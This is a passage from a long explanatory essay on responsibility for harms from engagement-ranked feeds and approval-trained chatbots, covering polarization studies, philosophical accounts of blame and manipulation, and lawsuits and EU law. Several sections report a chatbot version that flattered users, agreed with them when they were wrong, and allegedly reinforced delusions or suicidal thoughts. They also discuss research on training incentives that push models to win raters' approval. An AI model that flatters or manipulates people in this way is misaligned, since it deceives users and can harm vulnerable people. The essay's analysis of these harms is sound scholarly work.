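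Nobody has publicly demonstrated that a recommender in real use shifts people's tastes because the new tastes are easier to satisfy. This could happen even if the ranker scores one post at a time, because companies choose among versions of it by comparing how often people come back, which could favor a version that shifts tastes. To test for this, researchers would have to follow the same people's preferences for months under rankers trained over shorter and longer periods, which would be hard without a platform's help.

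### Do feeds harm the people who use them?

Researchers often look at affective polarization, meaning hostility toward the opposing party, because a change of political opinion is not in itself a harm. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on either affective polarization or well-being.

The largest studies also found little effect on attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for about three months, for more than 20,000 people each on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) that people spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different posts, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. Related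 experiments that reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts found no effect on attitudes either.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a person's hostility would drop if the company turned the algorithm off for a few months. They are much weaker evidence that the algorithm never mattered, because the participants had used it for years and kept the friends and pages they had gathered in that time. If feeds work as the X experiment suggests, switching the algorithm off is the wrong way to test whether it mattered. An experiment on individuals also can't measure what happens when parties and publishers adapt their posts to the ranking, as they did after Facebook's 2018 change, because everyone in the experiment still reads those posts.

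A narrower change did have an effect. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that rearranged people's X feeds as they read them, so the experiment didn't need X's permission. A language model picked out posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. For a week during the 2024 presidential campaign, the extension moved these posts up for some participants and down for others.

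The final version, published in *Science* in 2025, covers 1,256 people. Their feelings toward the opposing party shifted by a little more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when they saw fewer hostile posts and colder when they saw more. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally. The shift is small, but it happened in a week, and the researchers compare it to roughly three years of average change in the United States. It is less clear how long the effect lasted.

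The findings of the two experiments on X are compatible. Gauthier's team found that switching on the whole algorithm brought 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organizations, but also more entertainment, and some of these changes may offset others. Piccardi's team changed only how hostile posts were ranked. Their experiment shows that ranking can affect hostility and that a platform could reduce it somewhat by demoting a recognizable kind of post, but not that engagement ranking made Americans hostile in the first place.

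So the evidence of harm is mixed, and weaker than the evidence that feeds favor clicks. These experiments also recruited adults and mostly asked about politics, so they have little bearing on the lawsuits over addictive design, many of which concern children. An average can hide severe harm to a small group, as it did in the simulated therapy chats where a chatbot singled out 2 percent of users.

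### The case that demand drives the feed

Defenders of feeds can reply that ranking matters less than critics suppose, because people go looking for what they get. Some of the best evidence comes from outside social media feeds. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (2023), Robertson and colleagues compared the results people saw with the links they clicked and the sites they visited. People's own choices were more partisan than the results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about YouTube in 2024, using automated accounts that copied real people's viewing histories. When the accounts switched to following YouTube's recommendations, they ended up with videos that were less partisan on average.

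Defenders can also point out that no way of ordering posts is neutral. The chronological feed in the Meta experiment showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feed did. A chronological feed also gives more exposure to whoever posts most often. When the researchers took the algorithm away, people used the platforms less, which is at least a hint that they found the chronological feed worse.

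These are strong points against the idea that feeds lead a helpless audience step by step toward extremism, but they do less to show that a feed gives people what they want. People may use a feed longer because it is more valuable or because it is harder to put down, and we can't tell which from time spent. People's choice of feed is also limited evidence of what they want. In Gauthier's experiment, 76 percent of participants were using the algorithmic feed at the start, but that was X's default setting.

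The larger difficulty is that demand and ranking influence each other. Feeds depend heavily on the accounts people follow, but the X experiment found that the algorithm influences which accounts those are. A company that looks at its users' choices after a year of recommendations is therefore partly seeing the effects of its own recommendations. There was demand at the beginning, since nobody made these people interested in politics, and they decided for themselves to follow the activists the algorithm promoted. But click records alone aren't enough to determine how much of the later demand is the user's own.

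Users have some control over their feeds, and perhaps some responsibility for them. Narayanan noticed in 2023 that negative feedback had a high weight, so people could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking posts they didn't want. X's newer weights on negative feedback are also large. But if Ana replied to the stranger's insult to say that posts like this are ruining the site, the ranker would record her complaint as just a reply.

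## Who is responsible when nobody intended the result

Facebook adjusted its product according to people's reactions, and political parties turned nastier. OpenAI did the same, and its model began flattering users. Nobody had designed either result, so blame is harder to assign than for a forged bank message, where one person wanted the result and used a tool to get it.

### Control, knowledge and gain

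Before blaming someone for a harm, philosophers usually ask whether the person had enough control over what happened and whether they knew, or should have known, that it could happen. It also helps to ask who gained. People can be to blame without gaining anything, as when a careless driver causes a crash, but we can fairly expect someone who profits from a risk to spend more on checking for it. The profit also gives them a reason not to look too hard. Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that an AI system's makers, unlike its users, could foresee many of its harms if they did the work, but that they currently have little incentive to do it.

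HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, is a good case for these tests because users had preferred it.

Users controlled what they asked and whether they acted on the answer, but not how readily the chatbot agreed. Most had little chance of knowing that something was wrong. Cheng and colleagues point out that even a developer can't easily tell from one exchange whether a chatbot is being sycophantic, because personal questions often have no right answer to compare with. Users got a pleasant conversation, but some of them didn't benefit from it in the end.

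The raters in this case were users. Each controlled only one of a huge number of ratings, and none decided how much the ratings would count. A paid rater who ignores an instruction to check facts has done the job badly. But a user who honestly reports liking an answer has done nothing wrong, even if a million such reports help produce a model that flatters people.

Engineers had more control. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined HH afterward found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges users liked. Engineers understand better than anyone how such weighting affects a model. But they can often only advise on a release, so the staff who warned that HH felt off deserve less blame than whoever overruled them.

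OpenAI controlled the training and the tests, and decided whether and when to release the model. It also gained the most. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success, so the company had a commercial reason to want a version that brought them back. Its only serious defense is that it didn't know what HH would do.

That leaves the chatbot, which produced the words. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe a proposal by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that AI systems can be moral agents because they interact with their surroundings, can change state on their own and adapt the rules they follow. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, sets a stricter condition. It holds that blame makes sense only if other people's reactions can affect its target, physically or mentally, and that they can't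 affect present machines in this way. The chatbot also doesn't gain from a higher training score as a manager gains from a bonus. In any case, OpenAI could correct the chatbot without blaming it.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be nobody we can fairly blame. Normally, a machine's manual transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. For everyday objects, shared expectations about their use serve as the manual. Someone who lights a candle in the usual way and burns the house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode in normal use.

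The manufacturer of a learning machine can't fully describe in advance how it will behave. Matthias imagines an elevator system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The operator didn't tell the system to do this. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own settings since delivery, so nobody could have predicted or prevented this failure. The manufacturer also couldn't have removed all such errors beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame either of them. Society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

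HH only partly fits this description. It didn't rewrite itself after delivery, and OpenAI could test the finished version before releasing it. But OpenAI couldn't predict every answer because, as Matthias says, people can discover what a neural network has learned only by trying inputs and observing the outputs.

Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such elevators without properly warning of their dangers. He treats this as a separate question and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. For a chatbot, responsibility for releasing the product is nearly the whole question, and OpenAI could have kept its existing, less flattering version.

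### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The usual reply to Matthias is that people can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing the particular accident. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the crash and didn't know a seizure was coming. Most people would still hold the driver responsible, because the driver knew of the risk when deciding to drive. Similarly, nobody can predict every decision a self-driving car will make, but everyone knows that a car can hit a cyclist. According to the chapter, a responsibility gap may still remain if the kind of harm was unforeseeable.

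The chapter names the user, either the occupant of the car or the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, as the most obvious person to blame. This doesn't carry over to HH, although it would help the neutral tool argument if it did. People who get into a self-driving car know what a crash is, but few people who opened ChatGPT in April 2025 knew that a new training signal had made it more inclined to agree with them. OpenAI knew about the signal, so its position was closer to that of the driver with epilepsy.

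Matthias considers a statistical version of this reply and rejects it because knowing that 97 percent of elevators perform almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a given elevator will. That is true, but the objection is much weaker for a company with hundreds of millions of users. If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and one in a million goes badly wrong, the company should expect about ten bad ones daily. The chance of a day without any is about 1 in 22,000, so the company can be nearly certain that someone will be harmed, even though it can't know who.

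### What people knew about sycophancy before April 2025

OpenAI had its first warning before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, its language model powered Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

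Researchers then warned about flattery itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In 2023, Sharma's team published its evidence that raters reward agreement. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warned in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that, without constraints, a system trained by RLHF probably has an incentive to win its raters' approval by any means possible. Before OpenAI released HH, it had identified sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid, and its staff were already working on tests for it.

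The flattery was foreseeable, since researchers had named it and a competitor could measure it. The mental health crises were harder to foresee. The evidence from Replika concerned people who had sought out a companion, which is quite different from the case of the New York accountant whom ChatGPT told he was living in a computer simulation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the strange emails of March 2025 alerted the company to behavior it "hadn't seen before."

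A defender of OpenAI can object that harm looks more predictable in hindsight, because staff worried about many things and anyone looking back will pick out the worries that came true. Krueger said in an interview that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen," but this was after the harm was public, and she was talking about training chatbots to keep people coming back, not about this update. Without knowing how many other warnings never came true, we can't tell how much this one should have stood out.

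The objection is a good reason to count only what people had written or said before the release. Even by that standard, OpenAI had enough reason to test for sycophancy before releasing the model, and a test is a small burden compared with sending a faulty model to hundreds of millions of people. But that evidence doesn't show that anyone should have expected deaths.

The company already knew GG was too sycophantic before restoring it, so it can't defend the decision by saying the problem was clear only in hindsight. Keeping GG's other improvements may or may not have been worth the sycophancy, but somebody made that choice knowingly, so there is no gap in responsibility.

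Some of OpenAI's ignorance also came from not looking, which makes it a weak excuse. That spring, its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Heyndels argues that people who create new technologies for wide use have a huge responsibility to assess the possible harms.

### Many people to answer for one harm

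When several people are to blame for a harm, the difficulty is working out each person's share, which is a different problem from having nobody to blame. In 1987, for example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian coast, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else hadn't checked them, and the designers hadn't fitted warning lights for the captain. With chatbots, according to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), engineers, designers, platform owners, regulators and users can each point to the system's complexity to reduce their own share of the blame.

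In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. He starts with the example of a truck driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to shrug and drive on. The driver owes the parents an explanation, an obligation Kiener calls answerability. It applies to anyone who contributes to a type of harm they had an obligation to guard against, even if they took every precaution. He also denies that each person becomes less responsible when more people are involved.

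This separates the candidates for responsibility fairly well in the case of HH. A person who clicked thumbs-up contributed to the result but had no duty to protect strangers from flattery, so they have nothing to answer for. The engineers and the company did have that duty. OpenAI publicly explained what went wrong, which is roughly what answerability requires, at least toward users in general.

However, Kiener fills the gap partly by requiring only an explanation, and perhaps an apology, whereas Matthias was asking whom we could justly blame. Matthias could agree that the elevator company owes the executive an explanation and still insist that nobody is at fault.

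### Manipulation without intent

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence, which matters for complaints that a chatbot manipulated someone. Fault might seem even harder to find in those cases, because manipulation sounds deliberate. Under Klenk's definition, one person manipulates another if they aim to make the other do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons for it. In one of Klenk's examples, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until guilt makes her cancel the trip. He hides nothing, but he chose his method because it works.

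In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes manipulation as negligence about how one influences people. He later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the older word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan carefully. He also objects to the view, held by many philosophers, that manipulation must be hidden. On that view, an act would stop being manipulation whenever the victim noticed it, which invites us to fault victims for not noticing and to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

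This account suits training on people's reactions unusually well, because a return rate measures whether people came back, not whether they had a good reason to. To the extent that OpenAI chose HH for its return rate, the company was indifferent in Klenk's sense, though not wholly, because it also tested for intelligence and safety and regards return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Nobody at OpenAI aimed to convince a particular user that his business plan was brilliant. So on Klenk's definition, the company may have manipulated people into coming back, but it could hardly have manipulated them into their beliefs unless the chatbot had aims of its own.

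Carroll and colleagues deal with that possibility by asking about the system as well as its makers. They examine four features:

- The system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training.
- It has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves an objective. This implies nothing about whether it has a mind.
- The influence is *covert* to the degree that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
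- It causes *harm*, which is hard to define because people also change, often for the better, without being manipulated.

HH's training gave it an incentive to flatter, and the flattery could do harm. People noticed the gushing but couldn't see what had caused it, so it was only partly covert. Nobody has established that HH had intent, even in this thin sense. Carroll and colleagues accept that there is no agreed definition of manipulation by AI and no reliable way to measure it, so we can't say with confidence whether HH was manipulative.

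The two accounts have different consequences for blame. On Klenk's account, a company can't clear itself by proving that it meant no harm, because its fault lies in what it failed to care about. But manipulation isn't always wrong. Parents often steer small children by whatever works, and Klenk suspects that this is frequently permissible, so blaming the company also requires an argument about what was at stake and what more it could have done. For Carroll and colleagues, intent helps identify which systems will reliably act on a bad incentive, but it doesn't shift responsibility onto those systems. They write that they are "emphatically *not* absolving designers." *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that foreseeable harm could replace intent, as in negligence. The dates of the warnings about sycophancy would then matter more than anyone's motives.

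### When users choose the flattery

All of this assumes that the user did not ask for flattery. By late November 2025, however, ChatGPT's users could choose a personality such as "friendly." Adults can have sensible reasons to want a warm chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT and found that about 10 percent were positive about sycophancy or related behavior, some because users found it therapeutic, while about 9 percent expressed serious concern. During the debate over Replika, some OpenAI employees had argued that adults should be allowed to do what they want.

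Choosing a setting gives users more control, but how responsible they are for the result depends on what they know. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. The word "friendly" describes a tone but doesn't warn users that the chatbot may also give way when they are wrong. If the setting changes both, a person who selects it has agreed to the warmth but not to the errors. A label such as "agrees with you more often, including when you are mistaken" would be much less attractive, but it would make the user far more responsible for the result.

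An adult who has read a label like that, and knows from experience that praise makes them reckless, is much like the driver with epilepsy. If they lose money on a plan the chatbot praised, they took the risk knowingly and are mostly responsible for the loss.

The company keeps some responsibility even when users choose a chatbot's personality. It decides how far each setting can go, and a user who picks a cheerful personality hasn't agreed to encouragement during a suicidal crisis. The company also chooses the default, which many people will never change. And users can accept risks only for themselves. If a flattering chatbot helps persuade a man that his wife is to blame for everything, she hasn't accepted that risk, and both he and the company may be accountable to her.

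### How the three positions divide the responsibility

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her plan to open a bakery. She hasn't set it to flatter her, but it praises the plan warmly, so she quits her job and loses her savings within a year.

The defenses of neutrality by Pitt and by Peterson and Spahn both leave room to blame a product's makers. A consistent defender of neutral tools should therefore hold the user responsible for quitting because of what a chatbot told her, since she asked the question and made the decision, and also hold the company responsible for training the chatbot to say such things.

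Those who see only a difference of degree will compare the chatbot with a flattering salesman or a slot machine. The company bears more responsibility the harder the chatbot pushes and the more easily the company could have predicted the result. The woman bears less than the defender thinks, because nearly everyone has a weakness for praise, and Morrow's argument about television also applies to that weakness.

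Those who think these systems differ in kind from other tools will add that the user's own judgment was less reliable than she had reason to believe. She may have read the answer carefully and found it convincing, but training had favored answers that people like her find convincing. Unless someone had told her this, she bears even less of the responsibility.

All three can agree that the chatbot isn't to blame, that a fraudster who uses one is to blame, and that a company is responsible for its choice of training signal. They can also agree that OpenAI is responsible for HH, since it released it despite warnings.

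These views would differ more on a careful company that surveyed thousands of users, found them delighted and had no complaints from its staff. On the first two views, this is decent evidence that the company did what it should, as it would be for a maker of hammers. On the third, the survey repeats the check that the chatbot was trained to pass, so the company would still have to show that it had looked for errors in a way that didn't depend on its users' approval.

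## How courts and legislatures have divided the responsibility

The phrase "neutral tools" comes from disputes about Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, and American judges were using it years before anyone sued over a chatbot. Section 230, a federal law passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a man libels his neighbor on a forum, the neighbor can sue the man but usually not the forum. A company loses this protection for material it helped to create or develop.

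In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, considered a site that required people to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match roommates. The court ruled that Section 230 didn't protect the site for those answers, because it had helped to develop them, but did protect it for whatever people typed into an open comments box. The court reasoned that a company that only provides neutral tools does not develop the illegal material that people produce with them.

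Other judges extended this reasoning to recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms had introduced Hamas to new supporters. The Second Circuit ruled for Facebook, partly because the algorithms treated everyone's posts the same way and relied on information users had supplied.

### Algorithms that ignore content

The Supreme Court took a similar view of recommendation algorithms in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), though it did not rely on Section 230. The family of Nawras Alassaf, who died in an ISIS gunman's 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack, because ISIS had used their platforms and the companies' algorithms had shown its posts to people likely to be interested.

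The justices ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content," since they matched any post with any user who was likely to view it. He pointed out that criminals also use cell phones and email, and that we don't normally call the phone company an accomplice.

This makes sense as a rule about accomplices, who have to take part in a crime knowingly, but it is less convincing as a description of a feed. Unlike a phone line, an engagement ranker uses how people react, so it can favor posts of a certain kind without using what they say. The ranker in the example of Ana used only the predicted chances of a few actions, with no information about politics, and it still put the insult above the garden photo.

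*Taamneh* also leaves open whether a company owes its own users a safer design, which is the issue in most of the newer cases.

### Recommendations as the platform's own speech

Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying a dangerous challenge from a video that TikTok's "For You" feed had shown her. A trial court dismissed her mother's lawsuit, ruling that Section 230 protected TikTok because other people had made the videos. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived much of the suit. It held that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 covers only information provided by someone else.

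The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided a few weeks earlier. In that case, social media companies challenged state laws that limited how they could moderate posts. The justices said that the First Amendment protects a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts under its own standards, because this is expression. The Third Circuit concluded that a feed that counts as the company's own expression under the First Amendment also counts as its own expression when somebody sues over it. The court stressed that Nylah had not searched for the video.

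The companies can reasonably reply that newspapers also express themselves by choosing what to print, and that Congress passed Section 230 to protect websites that make such choices about other people's material. The Fourth Circuit took roughly this view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a case about the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church, and held that arranging and sorting posts is part of publishing them. A company's protection therefore depends partly on which court hears the case.

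*Moody* also did not address the feeds that matter most here. In a footnote, the majority said it was not dealing with algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online," without regard to the company's own content standards. A company can try to argue both that its feed is its own speech and that the feed only reflects its users, as defenders of feeds often say, but each argument makes the other less persuasive. A feed that only reflects its users is harder to call the company's speech, and the comparison with an opinion poll fails if the company admits to shaping the feed.

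### The addiction trial against Meta and YouTube

Plaintiffs can avoid much of this dispute by suing over a product's design. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) was an early success. Snapchat had a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving, and the parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash argued that it encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit allowed the case to proceed because the claim concerned Snap's own design rather than anything users had posted.

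Lawyers in Los Angeles used the same approach for a young woman known in court as K.G.M., who began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), they compared the apps to a "digital casino" and blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters for her compulsive use, depression and poor body image. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

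The jury decided whether the companies had been negligent, although reporters often described the case as one about defective products. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, so it matters what the company knew. The plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents, including a finding that 11-year-olds, who were below Instagram's minimum age of 13, were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps.

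The companies mainly disputed causation. Their lawyers pointed to medical records indicating abuse at home and stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. But the jury only had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, and a person can have several serious problems that make each other worse.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appealed to user choice on the witness stand. According to Michigan Public, he asked why anyone would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. An engagement ranker relies on the same inference, that continued use indicates a good experience. This inference is weak for anything people find hard to put down, especially when the user is a child.

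On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's 70 percent share is $4.2 million, and Google's share is $1.8 million. Good Morning America reported that the jurors split ten to two on every question about negligence and failure to warn.

The companies then asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside on free speech and Section 230 grounds, and she refused in June. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content, and MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding that K.G.M.'s harms flowed from YouTube's "design architecture." Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta says the case's legal theory improperly gets around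 Section 230 and the First Amendment, and it expects to win.

### Can anyone separate a feed's design from its content?

Meta's objection has some force. An endless feed of blank pages would not keep anyone awake, so the harm must depend at least partly on the feed's content. Kuhl answers that the *particular* content doesn't matter, much as a casino can exploit its customers whether its slot machines show cherries or cartoon characters.

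This works well for autoplay and notifications, which a company could switch off without changing what anyone posts. Ranking is more difficult because its whole purpose is to choose content, yet it also does a lot to keep people watching. In a parallel group of federal lawsuits, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred product design claims over endless feeds and over algorithms that promote addictive engagement. She allowed other claims, including those over poor parental controls and the difficulty of deleting an account. The two judges were considering different legal claims, but a company reading both rulings would have trouble telling whether the law holds it responsible for its ranker.

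An appeals court could resolve part of this question, but settlements have left few verdicts to review. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* reports that the second test plaintiff, a Florida minor, voluntarily dropped the claims against Meta. In the next case, involving two teenagers, Meta settled with one during jury selection, according to *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the remaining defendant, settled with both on November 2. Thousands of similar claims remain.

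### What Meta agreed to change

State governments have won far more money than individuals have. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The case depended on what Meta had told people, so the state could win without proving that any particular feature was addictive.

In August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, about a week after four of the states took it to trial in Oakland. It admitted no wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the total at up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. Most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta says it involved competitors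 because teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another.

Teenagers will get daily time limits, blocks on use at night, muted notifications during school hours and hidden like counts. They will also be able to switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalized. An independent auditor will check whether Meta keeps its promises.

These terms restrict how long teenagers use the product but mostly don't change what Meta trains it to do. A teenager who doesn't switch still gets the personalized feed, and the settlement does not address infinite scroll. Bansal and Hendrix quote Meetali Jain, whose organization represents people suing technology companies, complaining that the settlement relies on parents instead of confronting default algorithms designed to keep children from leaving.

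Other critics think the terms go too far. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers believe the states won concessions that courts would have struck down as unconstitutional if a legislature had imposed them. Meta can agree to limits on its feed even if the First Amendment would prevent a state from requiring them, so the settlement is poor evidence of what the law requires of anyone else.

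### Chatbots and the misuse defense

Section 230 gives a chatbot company less protection because the chatbot writes the answers itself. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became deeply attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. The company relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230, arguing that users have a right to receive what its chatbots write. It compared the case to earlier, unsuccessful lawsuits over songs and games.

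In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) slightly overstates this ruling by describing it as a rejection of Character Technologies' First Amendment argument. Conway wrote that she was not prepared at this stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, so the company could have raised the point later. She also treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed her reasoning.

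OpenAI has made a defense much closer to the neutral tool argument. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and encouraged him, and that the company designed it to foster dependence. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI attributed the harm, to the extent that anything had caused it, to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. It said that its terms require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users to bypass its safety measures. It also said that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

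If ChatGPT did repeatedly direct him to help, that is real evidence on causation, and a jury will have to weigh it against the rest of the conversations. The misuse defense is weaker. In California, misuse doesn't excuse a manufacturer if it was foreseeable, and a company that writes rules about self-harm and trains its product to respond to it has plainly foreseen it. OpenAI makes a related argument about an adult user in a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The idea of a user misusing a tool fits a person who hides a plan to kill from a chatbot much better than a teenager who confides in one.

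Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released HH, the version it withdrew for flattering users, so the withdrawal was not an admission about the versions he used. By the end, however, those probably included GG, which OpenAI restored even though it knew GG was too sycophantic.

No jury has heard the case. In February 2026, a California court combined it with other suits, 12 in all, which allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By August, the judge had appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

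Nobody decided to build the system's habit of agreeing with frightened people, so the plaintiffs have to identify the decision that produced it, which might be the choice of training signal or a shortened round of tests. K.G.M.'s lawyers did not have this problem with autoplay, a visible feature that an engineer decided to build. California law helps the plaintiffs because once they show that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

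Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge, as in New Mexico's case against Meta, is that the company made unfounded safety claims. The states also cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. This accusation will be hard to reconcile with the company's account of HH as a mistake unless the states can show that someone wanted the flattery, or knew about it and kept it to increase engagement.

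### European product liability

European courts have their own version of the neutral tool argument. A company that hosts other people's posts is generally not liable for illegal ones it doesn't know about, as long as it handles them neutrally, by "merely technical and automatic processing." The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats the company's own software differently.

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on a company's servers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and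 courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after its release.

The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm this behavior causes. The elevator maker in Matthias's example therefore couldn't excuse itself by blaming the system's own learning. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that the product was safe at release if a later update under its control made it unsafe, as HH did.

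Users also get help with evidence. A judge can order a company to disclose what it knows and can presume a defect if it refuses. The judge can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A company can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has excluded this defense. The defense would be weak for sycophancy, because researchers could measure it by 2022.

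The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss. The woman who closed her bakery after a chatbot praised her plan could therefore recover nothing under it, and neither could most people whom a chatbot merely misinforms.

Harmful content is also difficult for European product liability law. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian paper's column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a severe reaction. The new directive also says that information is not a product. A chatbot company could argue that a dangerous answer is only information, and the injured person would reply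 that it came from defective software. That reply seems stronger for systems trained on approval, because one fault can produce thousands of bad answers rather than a single error like a misprint.

### Does the EU's ban on manipulation require intent?

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The ban covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise make, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty.

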